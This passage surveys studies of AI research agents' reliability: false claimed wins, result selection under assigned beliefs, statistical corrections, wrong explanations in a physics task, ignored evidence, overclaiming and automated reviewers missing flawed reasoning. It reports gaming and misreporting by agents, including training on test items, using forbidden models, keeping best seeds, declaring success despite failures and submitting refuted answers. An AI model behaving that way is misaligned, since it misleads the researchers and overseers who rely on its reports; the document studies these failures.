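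Agents may also mistake noise for progress while they work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results for two tasks. The comparison covers 310 experiments from the nanoGPT speedrun, in which the agent tries to train a small language model faster than the current record, and 150 from Chip-Bench, in which it improves a hardware design.

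| Agent's verdict on the experiment | Real improvement, speedrun | Real improvement, Chip-Bench | Later experiment built on it, speedrun | Later experiment built on it, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, about five out of six claimed wins aren't real, because rerunning one configuration changes the result by more than most modifications do. A claimed win is still more likely to be real than a result the agent dismissed. These agents rely heavily on their verdicts, and 60% of follow-up experiments build on a win that wasn't real. A method developed this way may contain several parts that do nothing, each kept because of one lucky run.

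The problem is different on Chip-Bench, where experiments that agents called wins are no more likely to be real wins than experiments they didn't comment on, and agents build on the claimed wins no more often. The agents' verdicts seem largely unrelated to what they tried next. The standard for a real win is also fairly strict on both tasks, because an experiment has to beat the best result so far in its run. An agent that only meant "better than my last attempt" would count as wrong.

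Shi and colleagues also analyzed 91 runs in which agents post-trained small models, and the findings weaken the reassuring 2025 result on leakage. The benchmark's auditors ruled on 90 runs and found that agents in 11 had put test items into the training data or used a forbidden model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 typically looked up which test questions their model had failed, wrote training examples to cover them, and tested again. The GPT models seldom broke the rules. In three of the four cases where they did, they reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

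### The same data, opposite conclusions

In the social and medical sciences, an agent usually selects among ways of analyzing one dataset. It decides whom to include, how to measure the outcome and which other factors to adjust for. Several choices may be defensible at each step, a situation statisticians call the garden of forking paths.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. The four questions concerned immigration's effect on support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The instructions stated the agent's belief in a short paragraph but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then picked one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents did this for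 each belief on each question, producing 160 reports.

AI agents told to favor immigration tended to find that it increases support for welfare, and agents told to oppose it tended to find the reverse. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had studied the same question. Shuffling the data to remove any real link between immigration and support for welfare shrank the gap but did not eliminate it.

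In the logs, the two groups had almost identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when each agent chose its final analysis. In one case, two agents found essentially the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration agent added further controls because differences between countries might have distorted it. Either response could be reasonable on its own.

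An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts agreed with each other only modestly (0.30 after correcting for chance), so their approval doesn't prove that each analysis was sound. They also saw only a structured summary of the reported analysis, not the other 99 analyses.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that newer models seem harder to influence through assigned beliefs but still select results strongly when the request encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. A single analysis fixed beforehand would produce a significant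 result 5% of the time. An agent picking the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

### Sealed test data and fixed plans

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to withhold the test data until the end. The agent develops and compares its variants on separate validation data, and the final program runs on the test data once. If twenty variants are equally good, the one that scores highest on the validation data does so by chance, and its expected lead on the test data is zero. In the two systems from 2025, this would mean hiding test scores from the model that picks the experiments. Because an agent can read the files in its workspace, the test data should be stored elsewhere.

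The agent can't train on the sealed data, and the sealed set must be large enough to give a useful estimate. With 500 test images, an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is too imprecise to confirm a gain of 0.6 points. The protection also weakens with repeated use. If somebody runs the whole pipeline ten times and publishes the paper with the best test score, they have used the sealed data to choose which result to report.

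When there is no data to spare, the agent can commit to a plan before it sees any results. The plan should state the main comparison, the metric, the number of runs and how the agent will choose a winner. Fixing only some of these choices may not help much. Miao and colleagues specified in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate, but similar gaps between opposing beliefs still appeared, presumably because the agents had other choices left. A complete plan would prevent this, but Gunsilius and colleagues point out that it would also remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful as analysts.

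A plan written before a branching search like The AI Scientist-v2's can't list every variant the search will try, but it can limit the number of variants, specify the validation score used to choose between them, and require that the chosen variant be tested with new random seeds.

### Reporting every run

A 1.3-point gain is much weaker evidence if it comes from the best of twenty versions than if the agent tried only one. Readers who have a complete list of the runs can take this into account. Storing the list is easy, but reading hundreds of abandoned experiments takes a long time. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to extract the choices from the code and text of many runs. The tool groups the choices into forks, each with its options, and lets a person see which forks affect the outcome.

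Even a complete list can be biased, because an agent's earlier results influence which runs it tries next. Among Miao and colleagues' agents, the average analysis in the tenth round already leaned toward the assigned belief. The team therefore proposes comparing a reported result with analyses by many other agents, some with opposing beliefs. They call this procedure Agentic Bootstrap, and its output is an m-value:

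m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with an estimate at least as high, share with one at least as low)

Suppose 12 of 1,000 sampled analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one. Then m is 0.024, so the result is unusual among the analyses possible with these data. When the team applied this measure to the immigration study by human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5%. That suggests the researchers did some selection, though it could also mean that the agents explored a narrower range of analyses than people do.

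The m-value depends on which agents supply the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding agents with extremely anti-immigration beliefs could make an unusual anti-immigration result look ordinary, without any change to the result or the data. An unusual analysis may also be the right one, for instance if most of the others leave out an important factor.

### Correcting the p-value for the search

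Gunsilius and colleagues propose estimating how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on getting a good result, and correcting the p-value accordingly. Their method has four steps:

1. Save the code for the analysis that the agent reported, and run it on many random subsamples of the data.
2. Sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one and those where it is larger.
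3. Give fresh agents the original instructions and one subsample each, and record how often they choose the same analysis in each group.
4. Use the two frequencies to correct the reported p-value.

If p is the reported value, a is the frequency with favorable subsamples and b is the frequency with the others, then

corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. Fresh agents choose the same analysis on 32 of 40 favorable subsamples (a = 0.80) and on 10 of 40 other subsamples (b = 0.25). The corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.2425), or about 0.09, so the result is no longer significant. If the agents had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

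When there is no real effect, a p-value of 0.03 or less occurs in 3% of datasets. The formula calculates how often such a p-value occurs among only the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

The agents' own accounts of their searches are less useful. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not. Agents sometimes adjust for the number of tests they run, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the data also influences which tests they run. Not all agents select by result. On data from a well-known economics paper, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its choice when the result looked favorable.

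The correction requires that the agents accurately describe what they did and can recognize when two analyses are the same. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent", and they recommend having a stronger model check the matches if the analysis agent is weak. It is a strong assumption, given how often papers in the audits misdescribed their code. The agent must also behave similarly on subsamples and on the full data, and nobody may adjust the instructions after seeing results. The method doesn't yet cover time series or spatial data.

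If a request is very open, such as "find me something interesting", the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice, and a reliable estimate then takes many replays. If no replay chooses the original analysis, the method gives no correction.

The resources needed for replays depend on the research. Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68 each, so a hundred replays at that price would cost $168. Repeating an InnovationEval project a hundred times would take 300,000 hours of chip time. For such projects, sealed data and a few new runs of the winning method are much more practical.

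### Attempts to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. Under their proposal, a result is incomplete until the paper includes the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable version of the analysis, and reviewers could have their own agent try to break the main claim. Researchers have long known the value of such checks but often lacked the time for them, whereas an agent can both produce and test an analysis quickly.

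Fa and Culjak asked two agents to analyze the same US health survey with opposite goals. One agent was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no such link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first estimated that symptom scores fall by 0.0045 points for each additional unit of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second estimated that they rise by 0.0005 points (p = 0.855).

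These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. An attempted refutation is useful only if it could detect a real effect, and this analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link that the first agent reported. The second agent could fairly conclude that it found no evidence of an association, but not that there was no association.

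Some evidence already suggests that agents can do this kind of work. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER analyzes existing databases and can't run new physical experiments, so a flaw in data collection may affect all its tests.

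Attempts to refute a claim can also be reported or chosen selectively. An agent could run twenty checks and report only the five that its claim survived, or choose checks that the claim was almost certain to survive. This would be harder if a reviewer chose the checks, or if they were fixed before the main result was known.

Fa and Culjak focus mainly on biology and medicine, where a decisive experiment may need a laboratory or a clinical trial. Research agents that work on machine learning can usually run the experiment themselves. For method A, an agent could try to refute the result in obvious ways, by switching off the noise filter, repeating the comparison with twenty new seeds and trying a second dataset.

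## Whether the explanation and the scope of a claim fit the data

An AI-generated paper might claim that method A beats the baseline on image tasks in general because A filters noisy labels. Even if A's lead persists with twenty new seeds, the explanation or the scope could still be wrong. A checker has to work out what the experiment would have shown if the explanation were false, and then see whether the data rule that out.

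Four things can go wrong at this step. The agent may give an explanation that its own data contradict, such as crediting method A's lead to its filter for noisy labels when the lead is just as large on data with no noisy labels. It may claim more than it tested. It may mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, if A scores highest in the runs where its filter removes the most labels, the random seed could be causing both. Or the experiment may be too flawed to support any conclusion.

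### A baseline that barely works

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a paper. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work and judged the results. Claude Code, using two 2025 models, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted.

In one case, the agents tested their hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. Suppose the published baseline scores 200 points and the agent's copy scores 10. A new method that scores 20 doubles the copy's score, and both numbers may match the logs. But 20 is only a tenth of the published score, so the comparison mostly measures how badly the agent rebuilt the baseline. A bug in something both methods share, such as the data-loading code, could also be lowering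 both scores.

This is probably the easiest of the four errors to catch. The agent can write down the published score before it starts and stop if its own reproduction scores far lower. It does have to check the right files, though. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents declared success despite clear failures, and traced this to an evaluation step that read the coding agent's own reports instead of the raw logs. The writing step then added claims of "seminal contributions", which the researchers toned down in editing. They observed these failures in passing and didn't count them, so their four projects don't show how common such failures are.

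### The right answer for the wrong reason

A wrong explanation is harder to spot when the result holds up. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) studied this with a problem from particle physics. The agents had a simulation of a single light sensor buried in ice. In each simulated event, one particle passes the sensor, either an electron or its heavier relative, the muon, and the sensor records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether the two particles can be distinguished by arrival times alone at distances of 10 to 25 meters.

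They can, up to a point. A muon crosses the ice in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. Only a short stretch of its track sends light straight at the sensor, so the first photons arrive almost together, followed by a thin tail of stragglers. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, and their light arrives spread over about ten nanoseconds. A good measure of the difference is the early fraction:

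early fraction = photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first ÷ all photons in the event

At 10 meters this is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 meters only about four photons arrive per event, and the 50 events in a simulation run are too few for a reliable estimate.

The standard deviation of the arrival times, a more obvious measure, works less well. It is roughly 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 meters, but about equal for the two particles at 10 meters.

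Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts:

1. **Open question.** The agent receives the research question and the simulation, with no hint about what to measure.
2. **Five steps.** The agent must also plan its plots, run the simulations, refine the plots, write a section on what could be wrong, and only then conclude.
3. **Formula given.** The prompt defines the early fraction and explains the physics behind it.
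4. **Misleading background.** The prompt states that muons should have the larger spread, which is partly true, and that electrons should have the higher early fraction, which is false. The agent has to compute both and choose the best measure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received every prompt once. An episode, meaning one agent's attempt, counts as a right answer with a wrong explanation if it meets two conditions. First, the agent's method reproduces the claimed result on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent offered as evidence. Second, the agent's explanation contradicts those data, or the agent makes a general claim that only one or two distances support.

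| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula given | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All episodes | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

Some zeros in the table are not successes. With the five-step prompt, four of the five Opus agents gave up on timing, and three of those counted photons instead. They offered no explanation for their final measure, so they couldn't get one wrong. One Gemini agent with the open question is not counted because its answer itself failed. It claimed almost complete separation at 10 meters, but its own data separated the particles barely better than chance at that distance.

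All five Opus agents given the formula used it correctly and warned that it becomes unreliable at 25 meters. None of the five given the open question instead settled on the formula. These agents could carry out and criticize a sound analysis, but they couldn't come up with one on their own.

In all three open-question failures, the agent realized that early light matters but mistakenly defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of the event's own duration. By that measure electrons scored 0.92 and muons 0.69 at 10 meters, so the agents concluded that electron light has the sharper leading edge. Measured over the first nanosecond, muon light has the sharper edge. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a very late one, which lengthens the event. For example, if an electron event lasts 200 nanoseconds and a muon event lasts 40, their first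 quarters last 50 and 10 nanoseconds, and the 50-nanosecond window takes in nearly all the electron light. The difference vanished at 25 meters, where both particles produce about four photons.

All three agents were honest about the distances at which their measure works. That doesn't repair a wrong account of why it works.

### Episode 19

The clearest case came from an Opus agent that received the misleading background. Like the other four agents with that prompt, it calculated the early fraction, saw that muons scored higher, and rejected the planted claim. It then chose the spread as its main measure and defended that choice even though its own tables contradicted it.

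The agent wrote that the geometry of the muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its table gives 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 meters, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons, although the geometric account predicts the clearest separation at that distance. It also treated the spread as a good measure at every distance, when it separates the particles only at 20 and 25 meters. Finally, it dismissed the early fraction on the grounds that the direction of the difference wasn't robust. These are the early fractions the agent had calculated:

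| Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

A more direct test also counts against the geometric explanation. When Eulig pooled the episodes and removed the latest 5% of photons from each muon event, the spread at 10 meters fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Most of the spread therefore comes from a few late photons, not from the shape of the track.

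The agent's objection to the early fraction was better supported than its own table suggests. At 25 meters, the difference in early fraction between the two particles is too small to trust, and across the study their order was reversed in 11 of 26 simulation runs at that distance. But the spread, which the agent chose instead, has the same weakness at 10 meters, where the order was reversed in 10 of 25 runs. The agent didn't hold the spread to the standard it used to reject the early fraction. So an agent that passes an honesty test by rejecting a falsehood somebody else planted may still be too lenient with its own explanation.

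### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a cheap test for such explanations. A regime here is a range of conditions, such as short or long distances.

1. Write down the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Derive from it a prediction of which group should score higher, under a nearby condition that the agent did not use to support the claim.
3. Look up the result for that condition, or run the experiment if there isn't one.
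4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash argued in its five-step episode that electron showers smear out the arrival times, so electrons should have the larger spread at every distance. They did at 10 meters, with 5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73 for muons. But muons had the larger spread at 20 meters, with 10.25 nanoseconds against 9.10, and at 25 meters, with 8.84 against 6.61. These numbers were already in the agent's results, but a reviewer who read only the argument might well have found it convincing.

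If method A performs better because it filters noisy labels, its advantage should shrink as the labels get cleaner and disappear when none of them are wrong. One extra set of runs on clean labels would test this explanation.

The check flags four of the seven episodes. To catch the three open-question cases, Eulig recomputed the early fraction on the agents' own data with a fixed window of one nanosecond, and muons then had the higher fraction. Recomputing needs no further experiments, but the checker has to know the right measure beforehand, so this approach suits replications and benchmarks much better than new discoveries.

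Catching seven out of seven is less impressive than it sounds, because Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes. Two of the regime-shift flags are also debatable. In episode 19, the predicted direction at 10 meters was technically right (6.73 against 6.52), so the check flags it only if the prediction includes the size of the difference. In the misleading-background episode with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the flag depends on a reversal at 25 meters that is absent from the pooled data, so the reversal was probably chance. Chance can also make a correct claim fail. Muons do have the higher early fraction, but a test on a single run at 25 meters would have rejected this claim 11 times out of 26. The check needs enough data and an allowance for noise, or it will flag good explanations too. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, because it could happen to predict correctly under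 every condition tried so far.

The study covers one physics problem, and Eulig classified every episode alone, though some of the decisions were close. For example, the three open-question agents said that electron events concentrate their photons in the leading edge. This is true of the leading edge as they defined it, but Eulig read it as a claim about the underlying physics, and that claim is false. A second coder who disagreed with that reading could have cut the total for Opus from four episodes to one. The comparison between models is also rough, because the Gemini models ran in different software. Eulig claims only that the failure exists, and the episodes establish that.

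### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examines whether agents revise their conclusions when the evidence contradicts them. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, have a known procedure. Others, such as identifying an unknown compound from its spectra, require the agent to form and test hypotheses. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

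Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labeling, in two passes. It first marked the steps in a trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments. It then drew arrows between them, for instance from a piece of evidence to the judgment that uses it. A program searched the diagrams for patterns. A result with no outgoing arrow counts as ignored evidence, and a hypothesis that the agent replaces after contrary evidence counts as revision after refutation.

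Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, left at least one hypothesis untested in 53%, and revised a hypothesis after refutation in 26%. These percentages appear to come from 626 labeled traces, not all 25,000 runs.

In one published trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that its unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum to check. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed a signal from only three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

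The 68% is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence, since a single unused result is enough for a trace to count. The labeling rules also treat every response from a tool as evidence, even after a routine step such as copying a file. The labeling model saw 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later, and its instructions were to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. All of this pushes the figure up. The results for individual models also suggest that it is a poor measure of reasoning:

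| Share of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude performed best on the tasks but had the highest rate of ignored evidence. It also made the most tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused. The revision rates fit its performance better, since Claude's was well above the others. But an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, so a 26% revision rate doesn't imply a 74% failure rate.

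Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the AI's labels. They seem to have judged only the labels it assigned, so their agreement is weak evidence that it didn't leave out arrows, and a missing arrow makes evidence look ignored. The appendix also gives inconsistent rates of revision after refutation, with 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in its introduction but 41% and 21% in its table. The traces are good evidence that agents sometimes notice a contradiction and carry on anyway, but the exact rates are unreliable.

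Newer models at least sometimes give up a claim when the evidence contradicts it. All five of Eulig's Opus 4.6 agents rejected the planted falsehood, and in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 agents dropped attractive claims after a stronger test. Neither study labeled traces the way Ríos-García and colleagues did, so the results can't show how much newer models have improved.

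### Correlation read as cause

Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, works on existing datasets, mostly in biology. It analyzes the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, and links every statement in its reports to a piece of code or a publication. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists rate 102 statements from three of these reports. The raters couldn't see the code or papers behind a statement and had to reproduce the result with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

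| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Most of a report's conclusions are synthesis statements, which interpret the analyses and the literature together. Only 19 of these were checked, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. They are probably less accurate than the data analysis statements, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the developers chose the three reports. The developers say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to mistake statistical significance for scientific value. Links to the sources didn't prevent this, because a statement can cite a sound analysis and still overinterpret it.

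In one of its findings, the agent Kosmos inferred a mechanism from correlations. It analyzed the brains of mice put into a protective, cooled state and found higher levels of several nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and lower levels of the molecules from which cells recycle them. Cells can also make nucleotides from scratch. To rule that out, Kosmos checked whether nucleotide levels rose and fell with levels of the raw materials for new production. It found no strong relationship and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides.

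However, the data showed levels at only one point in time. A level can rise because cells make more of a substance or because they use less of it, and production can speed up without any visible change in the raw materials. With 17 mice in three groups, a real correlation could also have gone unnoticed. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

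They are less careful about another finding. Kosmos found that in aging mice, flippase genes, which help keep an "eat-me" signal off the cell's surface, were less active in vulnerable neurons. Nearby immune cells had more active genes for engulfing other cells. Kosmos proposed that the neurons lose their flippases and expose the signal, and that the immune cells then eat them. Mitchener and colleagues found a similar pattern in another group's data and in human brains, and write that the discovery "establishes a novel mechanism".

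Finding the same correlation in three datasets makes the correlation more certain but adds much less support for the causal claim, because aging could change both sets of genes independently. A better test would restore flippase activity in old neurons and see whether the immune cells then spare them. In this case, it was the people writing about the AI's result who overstated it.

### Claims wider than the study

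Scope tends to grow when somebody condenses a set of results, which an agent does whenever it writes an abstract from its notes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- describe a whole category without saying how many or which members it applies to
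- report a past result in the present tense
- recommend an action

One study found that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

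Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to significant (p = 0.064), so the result doesn't show that the model preserves scope.

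An instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies made the results worse for ChatGPT-4o, where the number rose from 65 to 80, and for DeepSeek, where it rose from 46 to 87. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24. Nobody knows why the instruction backfired for the other two, but the result is a good reason to test such prompts before relying on them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also applied the same criteria to summaries that experts had written for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, covering 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio suggests. If 30% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the AI summaries would have one, a little over twice the share.

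The criteria measure how broad the wording is compared with the original, not whether the evidence supports it. Some changes are harmless, such as writing that coffee "does not" increase a certain kind of irregular heartbeat where the study found it "did not". The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and were summarizing other people's papers. An agent writing up its own experiments has access to details of the conditions that an abstract leaves out, but it may also have more incentive to make the result sound important.

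### How often people overclaim

Human authors also overstate their results, so their papers are a weaker standard for comparison than one might hope. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whatever the motive. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 616 trial reports published in one month and found 72 in which the main outcome was clearly identified and not statistically significant. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 58% of these, and the main text's conclusion did in 50%.

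Later studies mostly agree. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin and found a median prevalence of about 60% for trials of this kind. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts across 93 heart trials. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in fewer, 25 of 71 trials (35%), where the authors often called a nonsignificant result "encouraging" or described a trend toward improvement.

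People also make the other errors described above. In one sample covered by Chiu and colleagues, 53% of 128 abstracts of nonrandomized studies used causal or similarly strong language that the study design couldn't support. In another, 56% of observational studies recommended a medical practice, and most of those didn't mention that a randomized trial should come first.

These rates depend heavily on the definition and the sample. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* reaches its figure partly by counting the omission of adverse events from an abstract as spin. The 58% applies only to trials with a disappointing main result, where the temptation to spin is greatest. We therefore can't infer that agents are more careful than doctors from the lower rate in Lee and colleagues' study, where the judge flagged 21 of 135 AI-written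 papers for misleading comparisons or conclusions.

A fair comparison of human and AI authors needs to apply the same test to both. Peters and Chin-Yee's study comes close, but it covers summaries, not research papers. Bai and colleagues used one checklist on interpretability projects by people and by agents, though mainly to test their automated reviewer. A more direct test would collect human and AI papers whose main result was negative and have the same raters look for spin without knowing who wrote each paper. The raters would need to know which result was supposed to be the main one. Clinical trials usually specify this in advance, but machine learning papers rarely do, whether people or AI systems write them.

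## What automated reviewers can detect from the paper alone

An overstated conclusion is often visible in the manuscript. A reader can compare the abstract with the results table, or notice that a claim about image tasks in general is based on one dataset. Reviewers who see only the paper should therefore be best at checking the last step, from results to conclusion. Automated reviewers can now read every submission to a large conference within a day. How much they catch depends heavily on the model, and most tests of this skill used models from 2025 or earlier.

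### How an automated reviewer works

The reviewer built into the first AI Scientist is a simple example. GPT-4o receives the text extracted from the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review guidelines. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system can generate several reviews this way and have the model merge them. The reviewer never opens the code or the result files, although the system has both on disk.

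Automated reviewers often receive general instructions. The prompt printed in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) has the model act as an ICLR 2026 reviewer and includes the conference's advice to human reviewers, such as working out the paper's goal, looking for weak points and keeping an open mind about its value to others.

Other designs divide the work or train the model for it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested some in which several agents each examine one aspect of a paper and then discuss the paper together, and others that use a model trained further on human reviews. For AAAI-26, a large AI conference, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built a reviewer with five stages that look for problems with the paper's story, presentation, evaluations,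 correctness and significance. In two of these stages the model can run Python to test formulas and snippets of code, and in another it can search the web. The reviewer then drafts a review, checks it for unsupported statements and revises it.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Developers often judge an automated reviewer by how well it predicts human scores or acceptance decisions, as Lu and colleagues did. Current models do well on this measure. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer's ratings. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, so the model may be no better than the third reviewer, but it is unlikely to be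 much worse.

This reflects human reviewers as much as the model. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's rating correlates at just 0.20 with the average of the other two.

Even perfect agreement with human verdicts wouldn't show that an automated reviewer can tell whether a paper's conclusions follow from its experiments. Conferences also reject papers for being unoriginal or unimportant, and they accept papers with errors that nobody noticed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. An automated reviewer that matched human verdicts exactly would also approve papers whose errors people had missed. For example, it would have been counted as fully correct for giving a 6 or 7 to the AI-written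 workshop paper with a 57% overlap between its training and test data.

A model may also have learned the outcomes of older papers during training. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, it recognized 28 of them. It named a first author for 27 papers, all correctly. Guo therefore used submissions that had not yet been decided and registered further tests against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

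### Conclusions that no longer follow

Dycke and Gurevych tested the relevant skill directly. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had GPT-4o-mini map the reasoning in each, from results to conclusions to the main finding. The model then broke one of these connections and edited the text so that it still read naturally. It made three kinds of edit:

- **Finding:** turn a correlation into a cause, reverse the direction of a causal claim, or delete a condition on which the claim depends.
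- **Conclusion:** add an outcome that no experiment produced. One paper's 5% gain in accuracy acquired an additional claim of a 7% gain.
- **Result:** weaken a result but leave the conclusion drawn from it. In one table, a score of 0.907 became 0.807.

This produced 391 flawed versions. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, small grammatical mistakes or a different layout. If a reviewer detects bad reasoning, its reviews should change more for the flawed versions than for the harmless ones. Dycke and Gurevych measured how the reviews of twelve automated reviewers changed in the number of soundness-related topics, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

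None of the twelve responded significantly more to the flawed versions on any of the three measures. The size of the response can be expressed as

z = |average change for flawed versions − average change for harmless versions| / standard deviation of the changes for harmless versions

Averaged over the three measures, z was at most 0.13. To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one by paraphrasing the original review, adding a comment about the planted flaw and lowering the score. The simulated reviewer's z was 1.70.

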